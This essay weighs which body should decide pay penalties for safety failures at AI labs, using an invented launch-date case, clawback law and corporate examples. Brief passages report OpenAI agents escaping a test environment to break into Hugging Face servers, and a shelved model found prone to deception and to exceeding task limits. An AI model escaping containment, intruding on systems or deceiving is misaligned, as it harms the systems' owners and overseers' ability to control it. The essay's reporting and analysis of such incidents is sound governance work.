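# Who should decide pay penalties for safety failures at AI labs, and how independent that body can be

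## Pay penalties for safety failures, and what it means to decide them independently

A pay penalty is a cut to an employee's pay that an employer imposes because of a safety failure. At a company that develops artificial intelligence, the failure might be a skipped test, an ignored warning or an unfixed security hole. The idea comes largely from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to make banks delay part of their senior staff's bonuses for some years, so that the banks could withhold that money if the deals behind it went bad. At an AI lab, a pay penalty would give the people who build and release powerful models a financial reason to take care.

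The deciding body is the person or group that rules on whether a safety failure happened, who answers for it and how much pay that person loses. Candidates include the remuneration committee, which is the board committee that sets senior pay, the lab's own safety staff, outside auditors, regulators and courts. Two labs also have unusual oversight bodies that might do the job: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that company's directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. All of these candidates face the same difficulty, which is that the lab's leadership (its chief executive, founders and senior managers) often has an interest in the decision.

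### How labs pay their staff, and what a penalty can take

Staff at the leading labs receive a salary, sometimes a cash bonus, and a stake in the company. The stake is usually restricted stock units, which are promises of shares later, or options, which are rights to buy shares at a preset price. These awards vest, or become the employee's own, in portions over several years, usually only while the employee stays in the job.

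Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president of Anthropic, receive most of their pay in equity. According to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, each now earns a salary of $1.4 million. In February 2026 each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units. The units vest quarterly over several years, as long as the holder stays at the company. At the $83 a share that investors paid when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, each executive's February units alone were worth about $200 million.

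Ordinary employees hold less, but the totals are still very large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the company's final prospectus and divided the pool by about 5,300 employees, which gives an average of $43.9 million each. The prospectus gives no breakdown by employee, so the average doesn't show what any one person holds. It also leaves out tax and the about $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, described the sum as a windfall. But more than a third of the shares, worth about $85 billion at the offer price, were restricted stock units that had not vested on the day of the listing, so their holders did not yet own them.

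The two kinds of pay penalty differ in whether the pay has vested. Malus cancels or reduces pay that the lab has awarded but not yet handed over, such as unvested shares. Clawback makes an employee return pay already received, such as last year's bonus or shares that vested in the spring. With malus, the lab still holds the shares, and an employee who objects must find a way to get them. With clawback, the employee holds the money and may have spent it or paid tax on it, so the lab must recover it from the employee, in court if necessary. Malus is therefore much easier to impose, and it leaves an employee with less leverage against an unfair ruling.

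Employees can lose shares without being penalized. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He lost all of it under the ordinary terms of the award, without anyone ruling on his conduct.

Where shares vest only if an employee stays in the job, management can already take away unvested shares by firing the employee. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported on three people who say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. A pay penalty could easily lead to a similar dispute, in which the employer alleges a breach, the employee alleges retaliation, and the employer has already decided who is right.

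Competition for staff is pushing labs to hand over shares sooner. OpenAI cut the wait before a new hire's first shares vest from twelve months to six in April 2025, and scrapped it in December. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* (2025), the aim was to let new hires take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any equity. Earlier vesting leaves less unvested pay for malus to cancel. A lab that introduced pay penalties on its own would also have to compete for staff with rivals that had none.

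### Whether any lab has such a scheme

No frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, appears to have published a pay-penalty scheme for safety failures that covers ordinary staff, though an unpublished one may exist. A lab could include such a penalty in its safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But the penalty could just as well be in a share plan or an employment contract, and labs keep many of those private.

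The existing arrangements most similar to such a scheme serve other purposes. Stock-exchange rules require listed companies to recover some executive pay after accounting errors. OpenAI's exit paperwork once contained a clause that threatened departing staff's vested equity to stop them criticising the company. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had never used the clause and would drop it, according to Business Insider.

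Nobody has given any existing institution the job of deciding pay penalties for safety failures at AI labs, so any comparison of deciding bodies has to rely on indirect evidence. That evidence comes from how existing institutions handle other decisions, and from other industries that do cut pay when things go wrong.

### The launch-date case

In an invented example, the launch-date case, an engineer at an AI lab holds $4 million of unvested shares and drops a planned safety test because a manager wants to keep a launch date. The lab releases the model, and it causes harm. Someone at the lab then proposes that the engineer forfeit 25% of the shares, or $1 million.

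The proposal is a case of malus, since the shares have not vested, and it has some basis because the engineer did drop the test. But leadership gains if the engineer alone takes the blame. A finding that blames one employee leaves out the manager who pressed for the date, the executives who set the schedule, and whatever arrangement allowed one person to cancel a safety test. It also gives the lab a culprit to show to customers and regulators. A finding that spreads responsibility upwards puts the leaders' own pay and reputations at risk. A manager has the same incentive to blame the engineer whether they are lying or sincerely remember the date as a target rather than an order.

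Between the dropped test and the lost million lie six steps:

1. Noticing the failure. Somebody has to see that the test never ran. If the model had caused no harm, perhaps nobody would have looked.
2. Finding the facts. An investigator, meaning whoever establishes the facts before the deciding body rules, reads the messages and interviews the people involved. Did the manager give an order, drop a hint or merely complain about the delay? Would the test have caught the fault?
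3. Ruling on responsibility. The deciding body settles whether dropping the test was a failure for which someone should lose pay, and how the blame divides between the engineer, the manager and anyone above them.
4. Setting the amount. Somebody must justify 25% rather than 5% or the whole award, and say whether the manager loses anything too.
5. Hearing an appeal. The engineer may dispute the facts, the ruling or the sum, preferably before people who did not make the original decision.
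6. Collecting. For malus, the lab cancels the shares in its records. For clawback, it has to demand the money and perhaps sue for it.

One body doesn't have to carry out all six steps, and whoever controls an early step can determine the outcome of later ones. If leadership picks the investigator, and the investigator never asks where the launch date came from, even a scrupulous deciding body will judge only the engineer.

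### The rule against judging one's own cause

Lawyers have an old maxim for this problem, *nemo iudex in sua causa*: no one should be judge in their own cause. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule attacks the maxim in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), an essay on American public law, but he also collects its history, including a version in the Roman law code of the emperor Justinian. Thomas Hobbes defended the maxim in *Leviathan* (1651) on grounds of accuracy and fairness. People act for their own benefit, so they make poor arbiters of their own disputes, and even a perfectly upright one would have a privilege that the other side lacks. Hobbes extended the rule to any arbitrator who stands to gain "profit, or honour, or pleasure" from one side's victory, and called such a gain an unavoidable bribe. That wider version fits the launch-date case, where the leaders are not the accused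 but would look better after a verdict against the engineer.

The leading English precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, concerned a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without a licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that the college's censors were acting as "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. The college also seems to have kept part of the fines. A lab that cancels an engineer's shares is in much the same position, because it wrote the safety rule, investigates the breach, rules on it, and keeps what it takes. At a company whose staff hold awards worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the money hardly matters, but the company's interest in who gets blamed could bias its ruling.

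Vermeule thinks the maxim is a misleading half-truth. Public institutions break it constantly, and he thinks they are often right to. Legislators set their own salaries. Federal judges rule on requests that they step aside for bias. Many government agencies write rules, investigate breaches and decide the cases they bring. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case very close to Bonham's Case, the US Supreme Court considered a state medical board that investigated doctors, had charges brought against them and then heard those charges. The Court allowed this, reasoning that a ban on combining these functions would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

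He argues that sometimes no impartial judge exists, so moving a decision from one body to another only changes whose bias counts. In other cases an impartial judge is available, but the drawbacks are too great. One drawback can be expense, which is why players in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments call their own lines. Another can be lost expertise, because the people who know most about a subject tend to have a stake in it. An institution may also lose its autonomy to whichever outsider judges it, and officials may lose some of their drive. He concludes that pointing out a conflict of interest in a proposed arrangement is never enough. One has to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

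The point about expertise applies fairly well to AI labs. Few people could judge whether the engineer's test would have caught the fault, and many of them will work at the lab or a competitor. The rest of Vermeule's argument applies less well, because he is writing about public bodies under public scrutiny. The framers of the US Constitution let Congress set its own pay partly, it seems, because they expected voters to notice if it took too much. A lab can cut one engineer's shares without anyone outside hearing of it. Vermeule's essay shows that some self-judging may be worth tolerating, but a private company has to create for itself the checks that voters provide for a legislature.

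### Five questions about independence

A body can be more independent of leadership in some respects than in others. Its independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who can remove it, who controls the information it receives, and who can overrule it.

Vermeule discusses appointment by citing the debate over independent commissions that draw electoral districts. Sceptics argue that the politicians who set up these commissions will choose members whose views they already know. A chief executive who picks a disciplinary panel can do the same, without ever giving it an instruction. Directors on the same board can also owe their seats to different people. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, while a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the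 votes for the rest. A board committee's independence therefore depends partly on which directors sit on it.

Alexander Hamilton said at the convention that drafted the US Constitution, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." This applies as much to an outside consultant who hopes for another contract from the lab as it does to an employee.

The power to remove a body's members works mostly as a threat. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of the state's districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Such open confrontations are rare, Vermeule notes, because members who know they can lose their posts tend to adjust their behaviour beforehand. A long record without dismissals is therefore weak evidence that a body is free to rule as it likes.

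A better-informed body is not always a more independent one. Courts keep people with prior knowledge of a case off juries, accepting less informed jurors to get less biased ones. A body deciding penalties at a lab also has to rely on the company for evidence, because the company owns the messages, test plans and logs. Leadership can influence a decision by choosing what to hand over, even to a body that it neither appoints nor pays.

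As for overruling, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has pointed out that unless appeals go on for ever, some person or institution must have the last word, and whoever has it is in a sense judging their own opinion. No design can avoid this, so what matters is who has the last word. If the chief executive can cancel the engineer's $1 million forfeiture, or restore it after the panel has thrown it out, the panel is only giving advice.

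## The board's remuneration committee as the deciding body

At listed companies, the board's remuneration committee, usually made up of perhaps three to five directors, usually has the power to cancel or reclaim pay. A lab that wanted to introduce pay penalties next month could give this committee the job without creating a new institution.

The remuneration committee already has the legal authority to decide pay penalties. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, the board runs the company and may delegate its powers to a committee of directors. Share plans usually name the board or the remuneration committee as administrator, with power to interpret the awards and make decisions that bind employees. If the engineer's award in the launch-date case contains a malus clause, the committee can cancel $1 million of shares by passing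 a resolution.

The committee is also the only body inside an ordinary company that can cut the chief executive's pay. A safety manager who concludes that senior executives imposed the launch date has to report that to those same executives. The committee can consider the engineer's shares, the manager's bonus and the chief executive's award together, and divide the penalty among them. It can act quickly because it has only a handful of directors, who can meet within days.

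Directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the chief executive. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue directors who made no real effort to monitor its most important safety risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The threat of such a suit gives a committee a reason to take safety failures seriously, but it also gives directors a reason to prefer a narrow explanation of those failures, because a finding that oversight failed at every level, including the board, would help anyone suing them.

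### The clawback rule for accounting errors

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered stock-exchange rules requiring listed companies to recover executive pay after accounting errors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, carried out the order in 2022 through Rule 10D-1, set out in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*. The rule directs stock exchanges to require a clawback policy from every company they list. Nasdaq's version, Listing Rule 5608, took effect on 2 October 2023, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. A company that fails to adopt and follow a policy can lose its listing. Controlled companies must also comply, according to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, so the rule began to apply to Anthropic when it listed.

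When a company has to restate its accounts to correct a material error, it must use the corrected figures to recalculate the incentive pay its executives received over the previous three financial years, and recover any excess. If a chief executive received a $3 million bonus for reaching a revenue target, but the corrected revenue would have earned only $2 million, the company must recover $1 million. Nobody has to show that the chief executive did anything wrong. Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, quotes the SEC's view that recovery should follow "regardless of whether the executive officer directly contributed to the error."

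The rule covers current and former executive officers. FORVIS (2022), another accounting firm, lists them as the president, the principal financial and accounting officers, any vice president in charge of a principal unit, division or function, and any other officer who makes policy. Congress didn't intend the rule for rank-and-file employees. It doesn't cover the engineer in the launch-date case, though it might cover the head of a lab's main research division.

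The rule covers only pay that depends on a financial measure, such as a bonus tied to revenue or shares that vest when the stock reaches a certain price. It does not cover shares that vest simply because the holder stays in the job, which make up much of the pay at AI labs. The rule would therefore not require Anthropic to recover the units that Dario and Daniela Amodei received in February 2026, even after a serious accounting error.

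Boards have very little discretion under the SEC's clawback rule. Orrick's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* (2022) explains that they can choose the means of recovery but can't settle for less than the full amount unless recovery is impracticable. Under Nasdaq's rules, the compensation committee decides whether it is, or a majority of the independent directors if the company has no such committee. They can find recovery impracticable on only three grounds: that paying outsiders to enforce the policy would cost more than the sum at stake, that recovery would break certain older foreign laws, or that it would make a pension plan lose its tax status. The amount to recover is hardest to calculate when pay depended on the share price, because the company has to estimate how the accounting error affected the price. It must also document that estimate for the exchange.

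A safety failure would not trigger Rule 10D-1, because a model could cause a disaster while the company's accounts remained accurate. The rule also gives committees almost no practice at judging fault, which a pay penalty requires, because applying it takes only arithmetic. In the launch-date case, the committee would have to decide whether a manager's message amounted to an order. A lab can write a wider policy that covers safety failures, but it would then need a deciding body that could judge fault.

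### Who decides an ordinary employee's case

The committee generally sets top executives' pay itself and leaves everyone else's to management. Delaware law lets a board authorise company officers to grant shares and options to staff, if the board limits how many they can grant and over what period, and the officers don't make grants to themselves. The committee then approves a total budget, and the chief executive or a small group of managers decides who receives what. The legal and personnel departments apply the terms.

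Companies have good practical reasons to delegate these decisions. The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs. If one in a hundred of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees faced a possible pay penalty each year, the committee would have about 53 cases to hear, some of them depending on technical evidence.

If a lab simply added a malus clause to its existing share plan, the engineer's case could easily go to management without any director seeing it. The manager who wanted the launch date, or that manager's boss, might then help decide whether the engineer was to blame. Their decision would still be binding under the plan. An engineer who had read that the board's committee administers the plan could reasonably have expected the committee to decide the case.

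Microsoft has divided judgments about security between managers and the board's compensation committee. In August 2024 its chief people officer, Kathleen Hogan, told staff in a memo published by The Verge that security would become part of every employee's performance review. Managers would consider it when recommending rewards, and poor attention to security could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. The compensation committee judged only the senior leaders.

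A lab could limit the delegation of pay penalties by requiring the committee to hear any case above a set sum, say $100,000, and any case in which the employee says a superior gave the order. The launch-date case would qualify on both grounds. The remaining cases would stay with management, which would keep the committee's workload manageable but leave most employees with the weaker protection.

Some forfeitures hardly need a deciding body. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic created a class of voting stock for employees that lapses if the holder goes to work for a competitor. The company only has to find out where a former employee now works and whether that employer is a competitor, which is simpler than establishing why a safety test never ran.

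### How independent the committees are at the labs

Nasdaq normally requires a compensation committee of at least two directors, all independent. An independent director can't be an employee of the company, and the board must conclude that the director has no relationship that would interfere with their judgment. The chief executive can't be present while the committee discusses or votes on the chief executive's pay. But independent directors can own shares, and companies commonly pay directors partly in shares, so they could lose money if the market learns that a safety failure started with the founders.

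Nasdaq's rules exempt controlled companies from the requirements for a mostly independent board and an independent compensation committee, though a company may choose to meet them anyway. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, describes the company as controlled under those rules. This follows from the founders' 50.1% vote, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic uses the exemption.

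Anthropic's board membership shows who could serve on such a committee. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post, described the board's seven seats in early October, before the listing. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held a seat filled by the preferred shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. (When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April, it also named Jay Kreps as a director.) The Amodeis are executives and could not sit on a committee that met Nasdaq's usual standard. A committee of the three directors elected by the trust would owe its seats to a body with no financial stake in the company, which is true of few pay committees.

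Without such a committee, the full board might decide, and two of its six directors in October were part of leadership. A board of six can also split evenly, and according to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force at the time. If the board had split three to three over whether the chief executive shared the blame for a rushed launch, the chief executive could have decided the question.

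Anthropic's mandatory clawback policy should become public with its first annual report, because listed companies have to attach the policy to that report. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits in the October filing includes equity plans, severance terms and directors' pay, but no separate clawback policy. Its absence is weak evidence about whether Anthropic has pay penalties for safety failures, since an equity plan can contain its own malus clause and the mandatory policy only has to cover accounting restatements.

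SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, said in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would be a controlled company after its offering and intended to rely on exemptions from certain governance requirements. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from the compensation-committee requirement, among others. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. His shares would let him elect a majority of the directors in a class vote, and his total votes would let him choose the rest. Even if SpaceX formed a committee of outsiders, they would judge a safety failure at xAI knowing that Musk could replace them all. At Anthropic, the founders have no vote on the directors whom the trust elects.

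The other large companies that develop frontier models have independent pay committees, according to the proxy statements they sent shareholders in 2025. Meta is a controlled company because Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, so he can remove the directors who set pay, although the board considers them independent. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, has a similar committee, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of its votes. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its chief executive, Satya Nadella, can't remove directors by his own vote. Formal independence may make little difference at any of these companies, because studies have found that boards chosen under a sitting chief executive are more generous with pay.

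Outsiders have less information about OpenAI's governance. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it was hard to know how well a company like OpenAI was governed because the law requires it to publish so little. She also worried that the prospect of profit might sway directors who serve both the OpenAI nonprofit and the business it controls.

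### What committees have done after serious failures

#### Transocean

On 20 April 2010, an explosion killed eleven people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and BP had hired. Nine of them worked for Transocean. In its proxy statement the following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history."

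The statement was accurate by the company's own measures. Safety accounted for 25% of executives' annual cash bonuses, and Transocean measured it by the rate of recordable injuries and the potential severity of incidents. Both figures covered the whole workforce, so one catastrophe made little difference to them. The executives received about two-thirds of the safety bonus available. Chief executive Steven Newman's total bonus was $374,062. After a public outcry, senior executives gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

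The committee was responsible for the formula as well as the payment. It had set the terms in advance and paid what they produced, which is a reasonable defence of the payment, since an outside arbitrator enforcing the same terms might have done likewise. But the committee could also depart from the formula, as the company had shown by withholding executives' bonuses for 2009 after four workers died that year. It is difficult to see why eleven deaths called for less. An AI lab that counted minor incidents could repeat the mistake and record an excellent score in the year of its worst failure.

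#### Microsoft

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In May Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity for the financial year beginning in July.

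The board also cut Nadella's cash bonus for the 2024 financial year. According to the company's 2024 proxy statement, he received $5.2 million instead of the roughly $10.7 million the normal formula would have given him, because he had asked the board to reduce the sum to reflect his personal accountability for security. The cut lowered his total pay by about 6%, but that total still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, most of it in shares. In the 2025 financial year it rose again, to $96.5 million, including more than $9.5 million in cash.

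Microsoft's case shows that a committee will penalize a chief executive who volunteers. It doesn't show whether a committee would penalize one who denied any responsibility, which a committee judging the launch-date case might have to do. Nadella proposed the cut himself, and it didn't reduce his much larger share award. In the committee's favour, it acted within months, reduced the pay of a very successful chief executive, and wrote security into later bonuses. A larger cash bonus in 2025 might also mean that security had improved.

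#### Wells Fargo

Employees of the bank Wells Fargo, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, opened as many as two million accounts without customers' clear permission. On 8 September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the city of Los Angeles. Its independent directors announced an investigation on 27 September.

A committee of four independent directors ran the inquiry and hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling to carry it out. The investigators conducted 100 interviews and searched about 35 million documents. The independent directors published the report in April 2017. Pay decisions went through the board's Human Resources Committee, which served as its remuneration committee, and the independent directors made the final rulings.

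The directors imposed the first penalties when they announced the inquiry, before the full report was ready. The chief executive, John Stumpf, was to forfeit about $41 million of unvested shares, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, about $19 million. In April 2017 the directors reclaimed about $28 million more from Stumpf and cancelled $47.3 million of Tolstedt's options. These penalties show that a board can punish its own leaders severely.

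However, the directors were investigating something that had happened under their oversight. In their report, they put most of the blame on senior managers and the bank's decentralised structure, and said that management had given the board incomplete information. This was the finding that suited them best, though it may well have been true. Shareholders seem to have had doubts. At the annual meeting later that month, the chairman, Stephen Sanger, kept his seat with only about 56% of the vote.

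Defenders can reply that the directors hired outside lawyers and published the findings, including some that embarrassed the board. They can also point out that the penalties came less than three weeks after the settlement, far sooner than a court could have imposed them. But the response was slow measured from the start of the misconduct, since the directors acted only after regulators had made the scandal public. By then management had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices. The directors' report said the board learned that number only from the settlement.

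## Internal safety and compliance staff as the deciding body

According to Wells Fargo's directors, managers knew the scale of the dismissals long before the board did. Safety and compliance staff at an AI lab would probably also know about a failure before the directors did. Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour and build safeguards against it. Compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own rules.

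In the launch-date case, a safety researcher waiting for the result might notice the missing test the same afternoon. The researcher could also say whether the test would have caught the fault, whether the team often skipped it, and whether an older test covered the same risk. A director would have to ask someone for this information, quite possibly the same researcher.

Staff at OpenAI seem to have spotted a serious problem early. In July 2026, a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months before, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote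 that executives had defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. If that account is right, the two employees understood the danger but couldn't get anyone to act on it. Supporters of letting internal staff decide penalties could reasonably answer that a lab should give such people more power.

Safety staff can also tell a sensible departure from the rules from a careless one. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy describes an October 2024 review of the company's first-year compliance. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it attempt a task several times. An outsider reading only the rules might have treated the lateness as the clearer breach. But Anthropic said it had used the three days to improve the tests,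 whereas leaving out basic techniques can make a dangerous model look safe.

But Anthropic was also judging itself in the review. It concluded that every lapse had posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Both decisions may have been correct, but an employee facing a pay penalty would have good reason to ask for the same leniency.

Full-time staff could also handle far more cases than a committee of part-time directors, and they would be more likely to remember how the last skipped test was handled.

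### Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches

Anthropic already has an internal procedure for finding the facts about some safety failures. In February 2026 it gave staff an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published the update on 24 March. The procedure would cover the dropped test in the launch-date case only if Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required that test.

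Suppose a colleague of the engineer notices that the test never ran. The colleague can first ask informally whether this might be a breach, an option that Anthropic added in the February update, and can then file a formal report, anonymously if they wish. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed an earlier version of the policy and found that Anthropic took anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system. Someone who uses the system receives a password and can log in later to answer an investigator's questions without revealing who they are.

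By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the policy. The RSO investigates with help from Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team. If the report is about the RSO, another senior leader receives it. In the version AIWI analysed, that person was Anthropic's president.

The board receives quarterly updates, as well as prompt notice when an investigation substantiates a report and the breach involves a material safety risk. This lets the directors step in, but whoever decides whether a report is substantiated also decides whether the board hears about it promptly.

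The policy provides no hearing or appeal for the person accused, although it protects the person who reports. That is understandable in a procedure designed to uncover problems, since an RSO who learns that a test never ran can order the test without punishing anybody. The omission would matter much more if the same finding could cost the engineer $1 million, because the RSO could reach a conclusion before the engineer had seen the report or produced the manager's message about the launch date.

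The RSO is also part of leadership. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, held the post when AIWI wrote its analysis. Under the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the RSO approved decisions to train and release models and handled reports of breaches. In the launch-date case, an RSO with those duties might have approved the release that caused the harm. A finding that blamed the schedule would then reflect badly on the RSO, while a finding against the engineer would not.

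The rule about complaints against the RSO would not necessarily solve this. A colleague who reported the dropped test would probably name the engineer, so the report would go to the RSO as usual. The RSO's part might come out only if investigators looked for it. Anthropic could fix this fairly simply by sending a report to someone else whenever the RSO had approved the release, whoever it named.

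### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff who review whether a model could cause severe harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, the group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees the process. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, leadership appointed the group's members and could decide without them, so that they could not block a decision by delaying it.

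The group judges models and safeguards rather than employees. If OpenAI used the same arrangement for pay penalties, the group might examine the engineer's test, conclude that dropping it was careless, and recommend a forfeiture of 25%. The chief executive could then approve the penalty, double it or cancel it.

Such a recommendation would still have some value if it were written, because a chief executive who rejected it would leave a record that directors or a court could read later. But the group could not impose a penalty that the chief executive opposed, and a recommendation to penalize the chief executive would go to the chief executive for approval.

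### Pressure from leadership

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which is much the same work an investigator would do in a pay-penalty case. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

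OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). But it gave no specific reasons publicly.

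Press reports give some possible details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

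Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They say they kept within the mandates of their jobs. Korbak had to deal with METR while OpenAI was still working out its rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni checked with managers, discussed the work with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

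Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email account. Wang had received it for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang told the executive within minutes, according to the letter.

OpenAI may well have had good grounds for the dismissals. A lab has to protect its model designs, and self-deleting chats destroy evidence that might clear or incriminate the people in them. Employers often keep disciplinary details private, partly for the employee's sake, and safety researchers can break rules like anyone else. But Korbak and colleagues say they heard rumours about a shared board-level memo and that OpenAI never put this allegation to them, so they couldn't answer it. Korbak says the company gave its reason orally and not in writing. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the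 three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

On either account, though, OpenAI investigated, judged and removed its own safety staff. Korbak said that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. A safety employee investigating an executive's part in a rushed launch would know that they could be dismissed too, and that they would usually lose their unvested shares. The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The researchers have an obvious interest in saying so, but it would be surprising if nobody had become more careful.

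Leadership can also weaken a safety team without dismissing anybody. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but it is undisputed that senior staff within existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk.

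Dividing the work by subject might be a good way to test models, but it would cause more trouble for a panel halfway through a disciplinary case. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had previously disbanded another group, the mission alignment team, and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team's leader became the company's chief futurist. A lab could break up a penalty panel in the same way before it ruled, and call the change routine.

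The best evidence that leadership listens to safety staff comes from the same autumn. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Jain said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

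Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Jackson credits the company for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be making such decisions.

A pay penalty would put leadership in a harder position than shelving the model did. Shelving it didn't require any executive to admit fault or lose a bonus, and OpenAI had a business reason to hold back a product that might deceive its customers. A ruling that a senior manager had pushed through an unsafe launch would embarrass leadership, however small the penalty. So although the Astra decision is good evidence that safety staff can stop a product at OpenAI, it's only weak evidence that they could penalize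 their superiors.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash or in shares

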